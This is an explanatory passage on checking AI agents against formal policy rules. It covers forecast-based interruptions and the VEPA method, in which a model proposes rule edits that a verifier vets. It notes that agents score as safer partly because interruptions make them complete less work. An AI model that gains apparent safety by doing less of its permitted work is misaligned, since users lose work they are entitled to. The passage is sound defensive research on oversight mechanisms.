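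The forecasts may not have caused any of the safety gains. When the researchers replaced Qwen's forecasts with irrelevant text, its safety score on the digital workflows rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. Frequent interruptions make an agent do less, so it breaks fewer rules.

These tests cover general safety, not company policies or guard code. Forecasts also make little sense for most business rules. For example, the records already show whether a manager approved a $250 refund, so checking them takes less work and is more reliable than predicting what will happen without approval.

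### Editing formal rules safely

Guard code has to change when the policy does, and a change that fixes one case can break others. In *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a language model can propose changes to a set of formal rules but can't put them into force. Each rule has exact conditions and a decision, "allow" or "refuse". After each batch of cases, the system receives feedback on its decisions and updates the rules in four steps.

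1. A model looks at the cases that the rules got wrong and proposes edits. It can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
2. A program called the verifier rejects any version with an invalid or conflicting rule. It sends the model an example of the conflict so that the model can try again.
3. The system scores each remaining version from 0 to 1 on how well it repairs past mistakes and how much it disrupts decisions that were right. It repeats the first three steps several times, then picks the version with the best balance.
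4. A new rule takes effect only once enough past cases support it. If later feedback contradicts the rule, the system suspends it.

Two rules r and r′ conflict if

d_r ≠ d_r′ and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅

where d is a rule's decision and Scope is the set of all possible cases that meet its conditions. In other words, some case exists that one rule allows and the other refuses. Every condition uses fields with a fixed list of possible values, so the verifier can find such an overlap even if no customer has run into it yet.

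Suppose the shop's rules include "refuse electronics after day 14" and "allow defective items until day 90". The verifier would reject them because they conflict over a defective tablet on day 40. The model would have to limit the first rule to electronics without defects. This avoids an order of precedence but makes the rules longer. For example, R4 would become "refuse refunds over $200 without approval", and every rule that allows a refund would need a matching condition about approval.

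To balance repairs against disruption, the third step looks at each version's weaker score:

score = min(repair, 1 − disruption)

A version with a repair score of 0.9 and a disruption score of 0.4 gets an overall score of 0.6. A version with a repair score of 0.7 and a disruption score of 0.05 gets 0.7, so the system ranks it higher even though it fixes fewer mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on a mixture of three safety and security benchmarks. It reached an F1 score of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best system that stored its lessons as ordinary text. Removing the verifier lowered the score by 0.13, while removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.03. None of the benchmarks tests business policies, but the method should suit refund rules well because their conditions are usually exact.

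The evidence requirement suits rules that a model has inferred from past cases better than rules that the organization has just adopted. It is based on a cautious upper limit for how often a rule might be wrong. If we start by assuming every error rate is equally likely, ten supporting cases and no contradictions give a 95% upper limit of about 24%. Fifty cases bring it down to about 6%. A shop that lowers its approval limit on Monday can't wait for fifty refunds before enforcing the new limit. It should enforce the owner's rule at once and keep the evidence requirement for rules that the model suggests.

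The verifier's guarantees also depend on accurate input. A language model converts free text, such as a customer's message, into the fields the rules use. If the model records a tablet with a cracked screen as having no defect, the verifier will reject the refund every time.
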